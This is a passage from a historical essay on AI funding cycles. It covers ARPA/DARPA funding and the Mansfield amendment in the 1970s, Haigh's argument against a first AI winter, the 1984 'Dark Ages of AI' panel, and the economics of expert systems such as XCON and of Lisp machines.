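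The capability explanation does not fit neatly either. The written claim was true, so it did not overstate what the methods could do, but the promised ability fell short of one that DARPA could use. Time would have closed part of that gap, because faster computers could solve the problems of speed and cost. They would not by themselves have freed Harpy from its fixed list of sentences. Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* describes Sphinx, a system demonstrated in 1987 that accurately recognised continuous speech from any speaker with a large vocabulary. Sphinx kept Harpy's style of network search but added statistical models trained on recordings, so it is evidence for that part of Harpy's method and against relying on the rest.

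The programme's end also differed from the cuts that followed ALPAC and Lighthill, because its term had expired and DARPA declined to renew it. It is therefore weak evidence about why sponsors withdraw funding early. It does show that a funder can stop paying even when researchers have done exactly what they promised, so where a project missed its target and then lost its money, the miss may not have been the reason.

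## American defence funding in the 1970s and whether the field shrank

ARPA had given its speech programme a written target and a deadline. Through most of the 1960s, it had instead given large sums to a few AI laboratories and asked for little in return. The agency abandoned that approach during the 1970s, and histories that describe an American AI winter in that decade are largely describing this change.

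### How ARPA paid for AI in the 1960s

J. C. R. Licklider set up ARPA's computing office in 1962. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of DARPA's later AI programme, describes an office with a director, a few programme managers, an administrator and one or two secretaries. The office often decided on a proposal within weeks, sometimes days, while other agencies could take years. Most of its directors came from the research community they funded and went back to it afterwards. Licklider had been on the MIT faculty, and when MIT proposed Project MAC, a large programme on shared computing and AI, he apparently reviewed the proposal alone before passing it to ARPA's director. He later returned to MIT and ran the project.

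Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), adds the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) to this group and lists nine other universities in a second tier. Project MAC spent about $770,000 of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell recalled that Carnegie Mellon told ARPA its plans only "in sort of general terms", and that once a grant arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

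In 1964 Licklider made a military argument for AI, calling it a key to advanced systems for commanding forces. But he defined the subject so broadly that researchers could treat their work as having no immediate application.

Funding terms began to tighten in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which he then had to justify to the Defense Department and Congress.

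### What Congress required, and when

The best-known restriction on defence research is named after Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana. The National Research Council dates it to 1969, while Haigh's 2023 article in Communications of the ACM dates such a law to 1973. The statutes support the earlier date, since Congress enacted the restriction on 19 November 1969 as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). Eleven months later, it adopted a much looser rule in section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970).

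| | November 1969 | October 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Required relationship | "Direct and apparent" | "Potential" |
| Relationship to what | A specific military function or operation | A military function or operation |
| Who decides | Not stated | The Secretary of Defense |
| Money covered | What that act authorised for fiscal year 1970 | Anything Congress authorised for the Defense Department |

Roland writes that the Mansfield amendment barred the Department of Defense from basic research and that Congress repealed it the following year. The 1969 wording does not mention basic research, although much basic research would have failed the amendment's test. When Congress passed the new rule, the provision it repealed by name was section 403, which limited payments for contractors' own research. It is more accurate to say that Congress weakened the Mansfield rule and applied it to more funding.

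Haigh may have meant a further restriction from 1973, but the rule was by then more than three years old. He also links the law to ARPA's renaming as DARPA, which Roland dates to 1972.

The two versions would have treated AI very differently. The MIT project to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes had no direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function, so it would probably have failed the 1969 test. It would have passed the 1970 test if the Secretary of Defense thought a computer that understood English might one day help a commander.

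Congress cut the amount it authorised for military research, development and testing by only 2.3%, from about $7.22 billion in the 1969 act to about $7.05 billion in the 1970 act. The amount for the "Defense Agencies", a heading that presumably included ARPA, rose slightly, from $450.2 million to $452.8 million.

So the law alone cannot account for much of a winter. Its influence came through the officials who had to comply. Roland reports that the department changed its procedures to fit the 1969 rule and then kept the changes. Roberts recalled more paperwork and a larger share of development work, which was easier to defend than research. He also said that the submissions to Congress about AI stressed "the possible impact" rather than the theory. The rule therefore gave officials a reason to advertise practical uses that were still far off, which made later disappointment more likely.

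The amendment could cause cuts even where no one had overstated an ability or missed a date, because a laboratory could lose its grant if its work had no military use. Mansfield was reacting to the department's conduct, not to AI. He thought its policies in Vietnam had shown that it was out of control, and that it should keep to its primary business. In section 205 of the 1970 act, Congress even called for more government support of basic research, with a larger share coming through the National Science Foundation (NSF).

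### Heilmeier's questions

Pressure on AI increased greatly in 1975, when George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer from the electronics company RCA, became DARPA's director. He mocked the agency as "NSF West" and insisted that it support the military directly. For every proposal, he wanted to know the limits of current practice, what was new in the idea, how to measure success, and what "the milestones and the 'mid-term' exams" would be.

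AI researchers were not used to this. By Heilmeier's account, a delegation told him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions, and he concluded that they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". The researchers might have remembered the meeting differently, but his account agrees with Newell's description of the 1960s.

Heilmeier asked for a stated ability and dated steps towards it, and the old grants had often contained neither. According to Roland, Heilmeier often found AI programmes too unstructured and unfocused to qualify. He was objecting more to a lack of specific promises than to a failure to keep them.

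Poor results still counted against the field. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's networking projects, had no trouble with Heilmeier because his networks worked and the military could already use them. AI had been slower to produce practical results than networking, computer graphics or time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, partly because its methods did not scale. Muehlhauser cites Danny Hillis, who found the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When Hillis joined as a graduate student a few years later, the laboratory had many new methods, but applying them to larger problems "didn't seem to work". A director looking for military uses would therefore have found fewer of them, so the demand for relevance and the weakness of the methods reinforced each other.

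Britain's Lighthill report may also have played a part. According to the National Research Council, it led the Defense Department to set up a panel, which included some of AI's major figures and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

Heilmeier's largest change was in the kind of work his agency funded. Roland writes that in the early 1970s about 60% of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied work, and that these proportions roughly reversed in the second half of the decade. Because Heilmeier also kept the office's total budget flat, basic research lost about a third of its funding, even before inflation. These proportions are for the whole office, so the loss for AI could have been larger or smaller.

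Some of the applied money still went to AI or its tools. Heilmeier paid for a simulated Navy command centre and promoted the development of Lisp machines. Roland adds that Heilmeier cut speech research for missing its benchmarks. That was a harsh judgement, since the programme's best system had met its target.

### The gap in the funding record

Spending by year and by laboratory would settle how deep the cuts went, but nobody seems to have published such a series for the 1970s. The figures that do exist cover other things:

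| What the figure covers | Amount | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI within Project MAC, 1960s | About $0.8 million a year | One programme, with no later figure to compare |
| Speech understanding programme, from 1971 | $3 million a year | All contractors together, on one subject |
| DARPA's whole computing office, 1975–77 | Level | AI was only part of the office's work |
| DARPA's whole computing office, 1982 | $82 million | After the supposed winter |
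| All federal AI research outside Strategic Computing, 1984 | $57 million | First year of the National Research Council's series |

The $3 million a year that Roberts committed to the whole speech programme may also be the source of the story that DARPA cancelled a Carnegie Mellon contract of that size in 1974. Somebody may have attributed the sum to a single university.

The National Research Council writes that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", though the agency wanted more reports and more tangible results. Its chapter gives no amounts and draws little on the agency's records. But Robert Fossum, Heilmeier's successor, told Congress in 1981 that DARPA's total funding had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976 after inflation. He had an interest in making the decline sound serious because his agency wanted a bigger budget.

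A laboratory might have received nearly as many dollars as before while inflation reduced their value and DARPA attached conditions to more of them. Researchers who had been free to choose their own problems would have felt this as a severe cut. The funding records may still exist, since Roberts had given AI its own budget line.

### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh asked whether the field shrank. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by an average of about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it, when the AI winter should have been at its worst.

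The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By then one member in eleven belonged to SIGART, which implies an ACM of about 38,500 people. It must therefore have had at least 25,700 members in 1969, when SIGART had about 620:

$$\frac{620}{25{,}700} \approx \frac{1}{41}.$$

The AI group's share of ACM members rose from no more than one in 41 to one in eleven, which general growth in computing cannot explain.

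Haigh also counted uses of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's large collection of English texts. Uses levelled off for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, which fits the same pattern.

Nils Nilsson reached a similar conclusion about funding. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made trouble for basic research, but says that "the promise of important applications sustained overall funding levels from both government and industry". He dates the field's "boomtimes" to roughly 1975–1985, a period that began with Heilmeier's arrival at DARPA. Nilsson led AI work at SRI, one of the laboratories that DARPA's change of direction hurt, so he had little reason to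 play down the damage.

### Interest is not money

SIGART's membership is good evidence of interest in AI but weak evidence of funding, because a programmer at an insurance company who joined out of curiosity counted as much as the head of a Stanford laboratory. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few prominent sites, many smaller ones, and "a diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" who thought AI might be relevant to them. If most new members came from that last group, SIGART's membership could have tripled while grants for AI research fell.

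Haigh also gives totals only for 1973 and 1978, so rapid growth later in that period could hide a bad year or two. Word counts are weaker evidence still, because critics use the phrase too. Lighthill's attack and the books against AI would have raised the count just as good news did. Haigh calls his two measures a first step.

Haigh does not deny that the leading laboratories suffered, but he argues that their troubles became the history of the field because their members and graduates were the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. The circle of prominent researchers was small. At the 1977 conference, Simon, two of his former students and a student of one of those students gave four of the nine invited papers, and Minsky and McCarthy gave two more. Haigh also found that the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from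 MIT or Stanford.

TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, an AI-generated summary of a podcast interview with Haigh, goes further. There, he attributes the idea of a 1970s winter mainly to MIT insiders writing in the 1990s, and accepts only that the elite laboratories had a funding "frost". The summary is a poor source for his exact views. The insiders also did not all agree, as Nilsson, who was one of them, remembered a boom.

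Haigh is right that interest in AI shows no sign of the decline that a winter would require, at least in the United States. His case on funding is weaker. Open-ended research at a few famous laboratories probably lost a good deal of funding, but no one has shown that American AI as a whole did. Roland's heading for these years, "AI Autumn", describes them better than "AI winter".

### What is left to explain if Haigh is right

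Without a general winter in the 1970s, three narrower events need explaining: the end of American machine translation funding, the British cuts, and DARPA's turn towards applied work. They had different sponsors and causes, and DARPA's turn was due in large part to a change in what the Defense Department wanted to buy.

Haigh's account also counts against both of the usual explanations of the winters. By 1973 Simon's ten-year predictions had publicly failed, and Lighthill had described at length how AI methods broke down on larger problems. If overstated abilities or missed dates were enough to shrink a field, AI should have shrunk then, but the membership of its main American society nearly tripled in five years.

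Nilsson's remark about applications may explain why. He wrote elsewhere that the field had turned to expert programs partly because general systems had proved very hard to build. Researchers had begun promising less capable systems, which both government agencies and companies were willing to pay for.

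## The warnings of 1984

By 1984 AI had money again. Companies were buying expert systems, and governments, worried by Japan's computing programme, were spending more. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the field's main American conference was starting to feel like a trade show, and that anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job. At that year's meeting, in Austin, Texas, a panel of six discussed whether the boom would end in disaster. AI Magazine published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Most testimony about the winters comes from people who already knew how things had turned out, but these speakers had to guess which disappointments would lose the field its support, and they disagreed.

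### The worst case

Drew McDermott of Yale, who led the discussion, had worried about the field's reputation for years. In 1976 he had written that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He told the Austin audience that experienced researchers felt "deep unease" because expectations might be too high, and asked them to imagine the state of things in five years:

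- The self-driving vehicles of DARPA's new programme, Strategic Computing, "fail to roll" and the programme collapses.
- Japan's Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and the Japanese government immediately gets out of computing.
- Every start-up fails, and large firms such as Texas Instruments lose interest.
- Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers rename their projects.

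He said some people called this condition the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the long freeze that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought even a milder version unlikely, but wanted researchers to guard against it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

The panel spread the term "AI winter", but somebody else had already coined it. An encyclopedia entry, *AI Winter* (2021), credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank. Minsky was not on the panel. One panelist, the *Science* reporter Mitchell Waldrop, mentioned him only as a fellow guest at a seminar Isaac Asimov had held that week. Schank spoke at the panel and talked of "doomsday" and "dark ages", but never of a winter. In 1984, *Fortune* reported both men's criticism of expert systems, which may be how their names became linked with the term.

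B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State also spoke. He later complained that the magazine had transcribed him badly, so only the gist of his remarks is reliable. He thought AI had already justified its cost, and he expected something milder than a winter.

### Schank's impatient companies

Schank, whose group at Yale worked on programs that understand language, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and was afraid of big business instead. Schlumberger, Xerox, Exxon and others had set up AI groups, but there were too few trained researchers to fill them, and many members had got into AI by reading a book. He expected these groups to produce less than their companies wanted. He thought the companies' presidents would then complain to officials "at the Secretary of Defense level" that they had spent millions on AI and had nothing to show for it.

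He did not think the complaint would necessarily be fair. AI might be able to do the work, and the people might be good, but it might "take them more years than anyone expected". This is almost exactly the timeline explanation, given about three years before the collapse. He advised anyone who heard that a company was starting an AI effort to ask, "When do you expect what?" This is a good question because a company that is vague about either the ability or the date it expects can be disappointed by almost any result.

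Schank's own forecast is harder to classify. Ten years earlier, another AI researcher, Eugene Charniak, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it in ten years. He now admitted that he had not, and that he might not in fifty. His schedule had been wrong because he had not known what his methods lacked, and he said that he kept finding "more and more problems about why things are hard". McCarthy had said much the same of the field's earlier forecasts when he answered Lighthill.

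The "dark ages" Schank warned of could come even if every sponsor was satisfied, because he was worried about losing researchers rather than funding. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research money than scientists to fund. Researchers were leaving for companies, where building products was easier than running a university laboratory. Schank said that if nobody stayed to work on the hard problems, the field would stop being a science.

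### Ohlander's late and failed projects

Ron Ohlander of DARPA considered disappointment normal. He had spent about three years at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, where practically every project involving computers had run into trouble. Many failed, and others ran over budget or arrived late. The government kept buying such systems because a few important ones succeeded. He expected AI to follow the same course, with many failures but enough "key successes" to hold people's interest. He also expected a shakeout before long among the makers of AI machines and expert systems, but he thought government funding would last and probably grow.

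Ohlander's experience counts against both of the usual explanations, because the Navy kept buying computers despite broken promises. A mathematician in the audience went further and suggested that busts happen regardless of what anyone promises. In mathematics, there were too few new PhDs in the early 1960s, but by the end of the decade many could not find jobs in the field.

Another listener asked why DARPA's revived speech programme would go better than the one in the 1970s, which people had come to see as a failure. Ohlander had not been there, but he had heard that politics ended the earlier programme and that officials had "sacrificed" it to new things they wanted to do. This second-hand account is consistent with the programme losing its funding after its best system had met the target. Ohlander put the chances of the same thing happening again at "nil", because awareness of AI was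 much greater and the head of the agency was enthusiastic. Neither reason offered lasting protection, since a director can leave and the next one may also want to do new things.

### John McDermott's four expectations

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon had designed R1, also called XCON, the best-known working expert system. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to turn customers' orders into lists of parts that fitted together. He agreed that people had false expectations of AI, but he doubted that disappointed sponsors would stop paying. He went through four kinds:

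- **Tasks.** Some people believe that computers can do almost anything, but they turn cautious when asked how a program might help in their own work. He was often the one proposing the grander system. Customers who got something helpful, but less helpful than they had hoped, would still be pleased.
- **Training.** Researchers say that AI systems are "easier" to build than ordinary programs, and listeners hear "easy". A manager may then send five or ten people on a one-day tutorial, give each of them a book and wait for a great system. But managers know that using untrained staff is a gamble, and they would not react violently if it failed.
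- **Success rate.** Some people may expect every project to succeed, although even experienced builders often find that they cannot build what they planned. As long as a reasonable share of systems proved useful, people would expect better luck next time.
- **Errors.** Some people may expect a program never to be wrong, when the best anyone can hope for is the performance of human experts, who also make mistakes. On finding this out, users would come to understand the technology's limits.

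In every case, he argued, disappointed people would become better informed. They would not feel cheated or take their research money elsewhere.

Time is not on the list and comes up only in passing, when managers find that their staff have not produced results as quickly as hoped. He therefore never answered Schank's worry that results would come too late even if the systems worked and the people were competent.

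Waldrop broadly agreed with him because he had found that lay people expected little once they discussed particulars. One listener disagreed, saying that companies that trained their staff from a book did have high hopes and controlled much of the money. Schank had also met a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert system companies. The developer believed that such systems already contained everything an expert knew.

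A bigger weakness in John McDermott's argument is that better-informed people may withdraw their support because of what they have learned. He was arguing against the fear of an angry backlash, but sponsors can stop paying without being angry. A manager, for example, can cancel an expert system after discovering that it needs permanent specialist staff.

### How the predictions turned out

| Speaker | Prediction | Outcome |
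|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott (worst case) | Strategic Computing collapses by 1989 because its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987 and then turned to other computing work |
| Drew McDermott (worst case) | Japan gives up at once | The project missed its original goals, but Japan kept it going into the 1990s |
| Drew McDermott (worst case) | Every start-up fails | Investors stopped funding start-ups, but the four best-known expert system firms survived until at least 1998 |
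| Drew McDermott (worst case) | No money for anything called AI, and projects change their names | Grants became harder to get, and many projects did change their names |
| Schank | Companies lose patience and complain to the government | Companies did lose patience, but the complaints do not appear in accounts of DARPA's retreat |
| Ohlander | A shakeout in AI machines and expert systems | It came within about three years |
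| Ohlander | Government funding lasts and probably grows | Federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, but DARPA was turning away from it |
| John McDermott | A much longer list of working systems in a few years | By 1988 DEC had 40 in use and DuPont had 100 |
| John McDermott | None of the four false expectations drives funders away | Wrong, at least about training |

The training problem did the most damage of the four. According to Haigh, the market for expert system software failed because most companies struggled to develop the skills to use it. DEC, the showcase customer, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989.

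Errors also mattered, though the comparison with human experts obscures how. Senator explains that the systems became unreliable when a problem lay at the edge of their knowledge or outside it. A physician can usually tell when a disease is unfamiliar, so the same overall error rate may be much harder to tolerate in a program. He also notes that the systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time. The evidence on success rates is weaker, because AI projects often failed for the same non-technical reasons as other software.

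Ohlander had said that what happened to the speech programme could not happen again, but DARPA's turn to numerical computing closely resembles his account of it.

Haigh also writes that the winter took place "just as described" in Drew McDermott's worst case. That claim is too strong. His *Between the Booms*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a 1986 peak to a low around 1999. But he found no evidence that universities dropped AI courses or that established staff left the field in large numbers.

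People had begun renaming AI work before the winter. A man from a Fortune 50 company told the panel that his group of four was replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". Schank wished he could check on them in two years, and the man answered that they would still be there. Later, according to Senator, research proposals used terms such as "machine intelligence" and "decision support". Haigh found that companies sold much the same rule-based programs as "business logic". Counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" therefore exaggerate how much of the work stopped.

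### The price of an honest date

Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had told Fortune in 1982 that researchers overpromised because money was scarce. "We found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", he said in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. He feared that the new fad would raise romantic hopes and end in great disappointment, "as happened before".

A laboratory could become locked into overpromising. If one laboratory asks for money to solve a problem in fifteen years and another says it needs five, a sponsor who cannot judge the methods will probably choose the second. If that laboratory has delivered less than it promised after five years, a more modest proposal would look like an admission of failure, so it promises more. Hans Moravec remembered ARPA's grantees doing this.

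The honest laboratory in this example loses its funding at once, while the other may never lose funding. If the sponsor eventually gives up on AI, it stops paying the honest researchers too. Drew McDermott's call for self-discipline faced this problem. A researcher who followed it alone would take all the losses, while the whole field would benefit.

Private investors created a similar pressure. In *AI*, a talk about his career, Gabriel (2024) recalls starting a Lisp company in 1984. To raise a lot of money without giving up most of the company, he and his co-founder worked out "the most outrageous predictions of market sizes that didn't revolt us as scientists". The memory is forty years old, but it reflects poorly on him, which is a reason to believe it. A sales forecast also implies claims about capability and timing, because customers will buy a product by a given year only if it works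 by then.

Winston's explanation fits the lean years better than 1984. DARPA then had more research money than people to spend it on, and Senator finds that articles from 1985 and 1986 assumed AI scientists were scarce and could choose among sponsors. Researchers with that much bargaining power could have given honest dates at little risk, though founders competing for venture capital had less freedom.

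Honesty might not have cost the field its funding, either. The speech researchers had been candid with ARPA in 1971 and still got five years of support, though none after that. Investors were also warned. Fortune cautioned in 1982, as Dreyfus had, against treating a simple program as the first step to an intelligent machine. In 1984 it said that the uses in which expert systems were likely to improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few", but companies still went on investing for several years.

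A listener asked all the panel's speakers whether AI would be a commercial success within ten to fifteen years, or would take twenty to forty, as television and the telephone had. None of them gave a year. Schank replied that people should not confuse AI with the commercial products derived from it, and John McDermott said that better programs would keep coming.

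## Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1980–1993

The speakers at the 1984 panel disagreed about whether companies would keep paying for AI once they knew its limits. Companies were mostly buying expert systems, along with Lisp machines to develop them on. *AI Winter* dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987 and the decline of expert systems to 1993. Only the decline of expert systems had much to do with what researchers had promised.

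### Rules and knowledge engineers

An expert system stores its knowledge separately from the program that applies it. The knowledge is a list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The program, called an inference engine, checks the rules against the facts of a case, applies one whose conditions all hold, and records the result as a new fact. It repeats this until no rule applies.

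XCON, the program that checked and completed orders for DEC's VAX computers, is a good example. Its designer, John McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes the constraints on connecting disk drives to a VAX. In simplified form, three of them are:

1. If the order has more than eight drives for each disk adaptor, add a disk adaptor.
2. If the order has more than three adaptors of all kinds and no expansion cabinet, add an expansion cabinet.
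3. If the order has more than seven adaptors, one memory controller and only one expansion cabinet, add a second cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders ten disk drives, one disk adaptor and two adaptors for other devices. At first only rule 1 applies, because the order has exactly three adaptors. The engine adds a disk adaptor, which makes four, so rule 2 now applies and the engine adds a cabinet. Rule 3 does not apply, so the engine stops. Nobody had to write an instruction to check the cabinets after adding an adaptor. Other systems, such as the medical program Mycin, worked backwards from a possible conclusion, checking whether the facts supported it.

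This design largely avoided the combinatorial explosion. In a shorter paper from the same year, McDermott (1980), also in *R1*, counted an average of three rules that could follow each rule, and about 800 steps for a typical order. A program that had to try every sequence might face as many as

$$3^{800} \approx 10^{382}$$

of them. XCON rarely had to try more than one, because its conditions were specific enough to pick out an acceptable next step. Only the placing of certain circuit boards sometimes required it to compare alternatives. Lighthill had said in 1973 that programs succeeded when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and XCON did exactly that.

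A "knowledge engineer" supplied the knowledge by interviewing experts, writing rules, running them on test cases and taking the mistakes back to the experts. McDermott found that much of what DEC's experts knew was not written down. They could describe the task in outline, but they remembered the special cases only when they saw the program get one wrong. He then corrected the faulty rule or split it into two. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott recalls his surprise that the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

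### XCON at DEC

DEC let customers choose freely among some 420 components, and a typical computer contained about 90 of them. Staff called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts. DEC had tried three times to automate the work with ordinary programming before McDermott, at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an expert system in December 1978.

Four months later he demonstrated a version with about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He guessed that an adequate version would take another four or five months, a suggestion that "somehow became a commitment" to get 75% of orders right by the end of September 1979. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare. Six experts then checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, most in details finer than those the human editors worked out.

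DEC's staff now expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right before long. Instead, between May and December 1980, its users reported problems with about 40% of orders, and many people were disturbed. McDermott says that the reports fell fairly evenly into five classes, two of which were not the program's fault: mistakes in the data that people had typed in, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The other three were wrong rules, missing rules and wrong descriptions of components. If each report concerned one order, XCON itself was wrong on about

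$$40\% \times \tfrac{3}{5} = 24\%$$

of orders, so it was still achieving roughly the 75% that McDermott had promised. People were disappointed because they had moved on to a higher figure.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik report in *Expert Systems* (1986) that DEC almost cancelled its XCON project three times, because the name "expert system" had led people to expect an "instant expert". By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. The near-cancellations therefore fit the timeline explanation well. The method could do the job but needed longer than DEC expected, and DEC could easily have lost patience, stopped the project and concluded that the method would never work.

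The work did not end when the program became good:

| Date | Rules in XCON | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | First demonstration |
| September 1979 | 750 | Delivery to DEC |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | Rewritten without redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and corrections |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Also the more complicated PDP-11 family |
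| Later estimate | Up to 6,000 | In regular use |

The 1980 version of XCON had 772 rules. Histories often say it started with 480, but that figure counts only the rules about configuring computers.

In 1980 McDermott wrote that refining and extending such a system was "quite easy". He had some grounds for this. When a factory asked for a way to handle incomplete orders, he and two DEC engineers added one in less than a month of work, with almost no change to the existing rules. But he was describing a small program he had written himself. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take it over. Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

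XCON was hard to maintain because DEC's products kept changing. Wright (1993) reports DEC's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year, and calls keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback of the approach. If that share held for all 6,000 rules, the staff had to revise about ten rules every working day. They also had to check that each revision did not break other rules, since any rule may depend on facts that another one adds.

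In a reader's comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, someone who says he helped bring XCON into DEC describes problems with its rules. He says new rules often sent the program into an endless loop, and the programmers eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a set order. This gave up much of the advantage of having rules run whenever they are relevant. The comment is signed only with a first name and dates from decades later, so it is weak evidence on its own. However, its claim that early versions left some of the hardest work to ordinary Lisp code agrees with McDermott's account.

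Even so, XCON was a very good investment. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. An order that arrived without a vital cable delayed payment, because customers paid for a computer only once it was working. If the savings were still that large in 1989, they came to about $680,000 for each of the 59 people then maintaining DEC's expert systems, far more than a programmer cost.

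Other companies had less reason to expect the same. McDermott thought configuring the VAX was a task of "perfect size", detailed enough to be worth automating but not so detailed that it would strain the methods. DEC had nearly started with the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components. He believed that if it had, the company would probably never have adopted the program.

### What the vendors sold

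Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three companies in the field, was the most prominent advocate of expert systems. According to Haigh, he maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional. XCON's history suggests that this was too few. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of the 2,500 rules that DEC added to the original program refined its existing work, and the rest covered new computers and new tasks such as planning floor layouts. So even the original job took roughly 2,000 rules, and configuring computers is a better-defined problem than practising medicine.

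The vendors' main product was the expert system shell, an inference engine with no rules in it. Feigenbaum's group had made the first well-known one, Emycin, by taking the medical knowledge out of Mycin. Shells looked like an ideal product because a company could write one once and sell it to hospitals, banks and factories. But Senator explains that most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring the knowledge, which shells did not include. Customers wanted finished systems for their own industry.

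*AI memories* is an account by someone who worked with the vendors in the 1980s and earned his largest investment banking bonus by helping one of them, Teknowledge, raise money. He recalls that Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a "Wine Advisor" of about 40 rules that chose a bottle to go with a meal. When he suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. He now thinks this should have warned him how hard the technology was to use, since even the vendor could not spare the effort to build a substantial system with its own tool.

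Figures for the size of the boom vary in what they cover:

| What the figure covers | Amount | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in expert systems, 1985 (Senator) | About $1 billion | A typical estimate, with no method given |
| The whole AI industry, 1980 and 1988 (a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes) | From a few million dollars to billions | Includes robots, vision systems and special hardware |
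| DuPont's savings, 1988 (the same textbook) | $10 million a year | From 100 systems, with 500 more in development |
| United Airlines' gains from a pricing system, 1984 (Software Memories) | Over $100 million a year | One speaker's remark, which the listener took for a slip |

None of these gives the vendors' own sales. Software Memories says the expert systems business "never grew to be very large", which could be true alongside the bigger totals if most of the money went on hardware and companies' own staff.

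### Ability, schedule and price

Buyers' complaints about what expert systems could do had the same source, the kind of knowledge the rules contained. Mycin's rules linked symptoms to diseases, but Bobrow and colleagues point out that it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms, so it could not reason through a case its rules didn't cover. Some research programs, such as Sophie, which diagnosed faults in devices, did reason from basic principles, but in 1986 they were too slow for large practical problems.

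Expert systems also could not learn, so they did not benefit from the records a company already kept. This is probably why, as Software Memories notes, few of them served marketing departments. Vendors who said such a program would equal a human expert overstated its ability, because a human expert learns from recent cases, and the program had to be rewritten to take account of them.

Companies misjudged schedules too, but by much less than Simon and Minsky had. DEC's managers expected a reliable XCON within months, but it took a few years. Schlumberger had a prototype of its Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil wells, in 1980, but it was so slow that the company had to rebuild it, which took until 1983. Training staff also took time. After its difficulties with XCON, DEC set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, so a company that started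 with untrained engineers could expect to wait about a year before they were very useful. These were successful projects at large firms, and smaller buyers may have had longer delays. But a delay of a few years does not explain why the customers never came back.

Price explains more. DuPont's figures imply savings of about $100,000 a year for each system in use. DEC had 59 people maintaining some 40 systems, about one and a half per system. At that ratio, wages and overheads would have consumed most or all of DuPont's savings. DuPont's systems were presumably simpler and needed less maintenance, since it was building 500 more, but the comparison shows how little specialist staff time the savings from an ordinary application could cover. Haigh adds that a shortage of AI specialists had driven up their wages.

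Expert systems were expensive largely because of the abilities they lacked. They could not learn, so people had to update them, and they failed unpredictably, so people had to check them. A manager who cancelled one in 1990 might have agreed that it worked and had arrived more or less on time, but cost more than it was worth. Vendors had described the systems as a way to replace scarce, expensive experts, but buyers found that they had to hire other scarce, expensive experts to update and check them.

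### The fall of the Lisp machine makers

A variable in Lisp can hold any kind of value, so a computer must check that two values are numbers before adding them. On conventional hardware, these checks could make an addition take five times as long. A Lisp machine did the checks and the addition at the same time, and it also came with excellent tools for writing programs.

Programmers at MIT's AI laboratory built the first Lisp machines in the 1970s, and two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., came out of the laboratory. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold their own machines. Symbolics charged $70,000 for its first model and made about a hundred of them.

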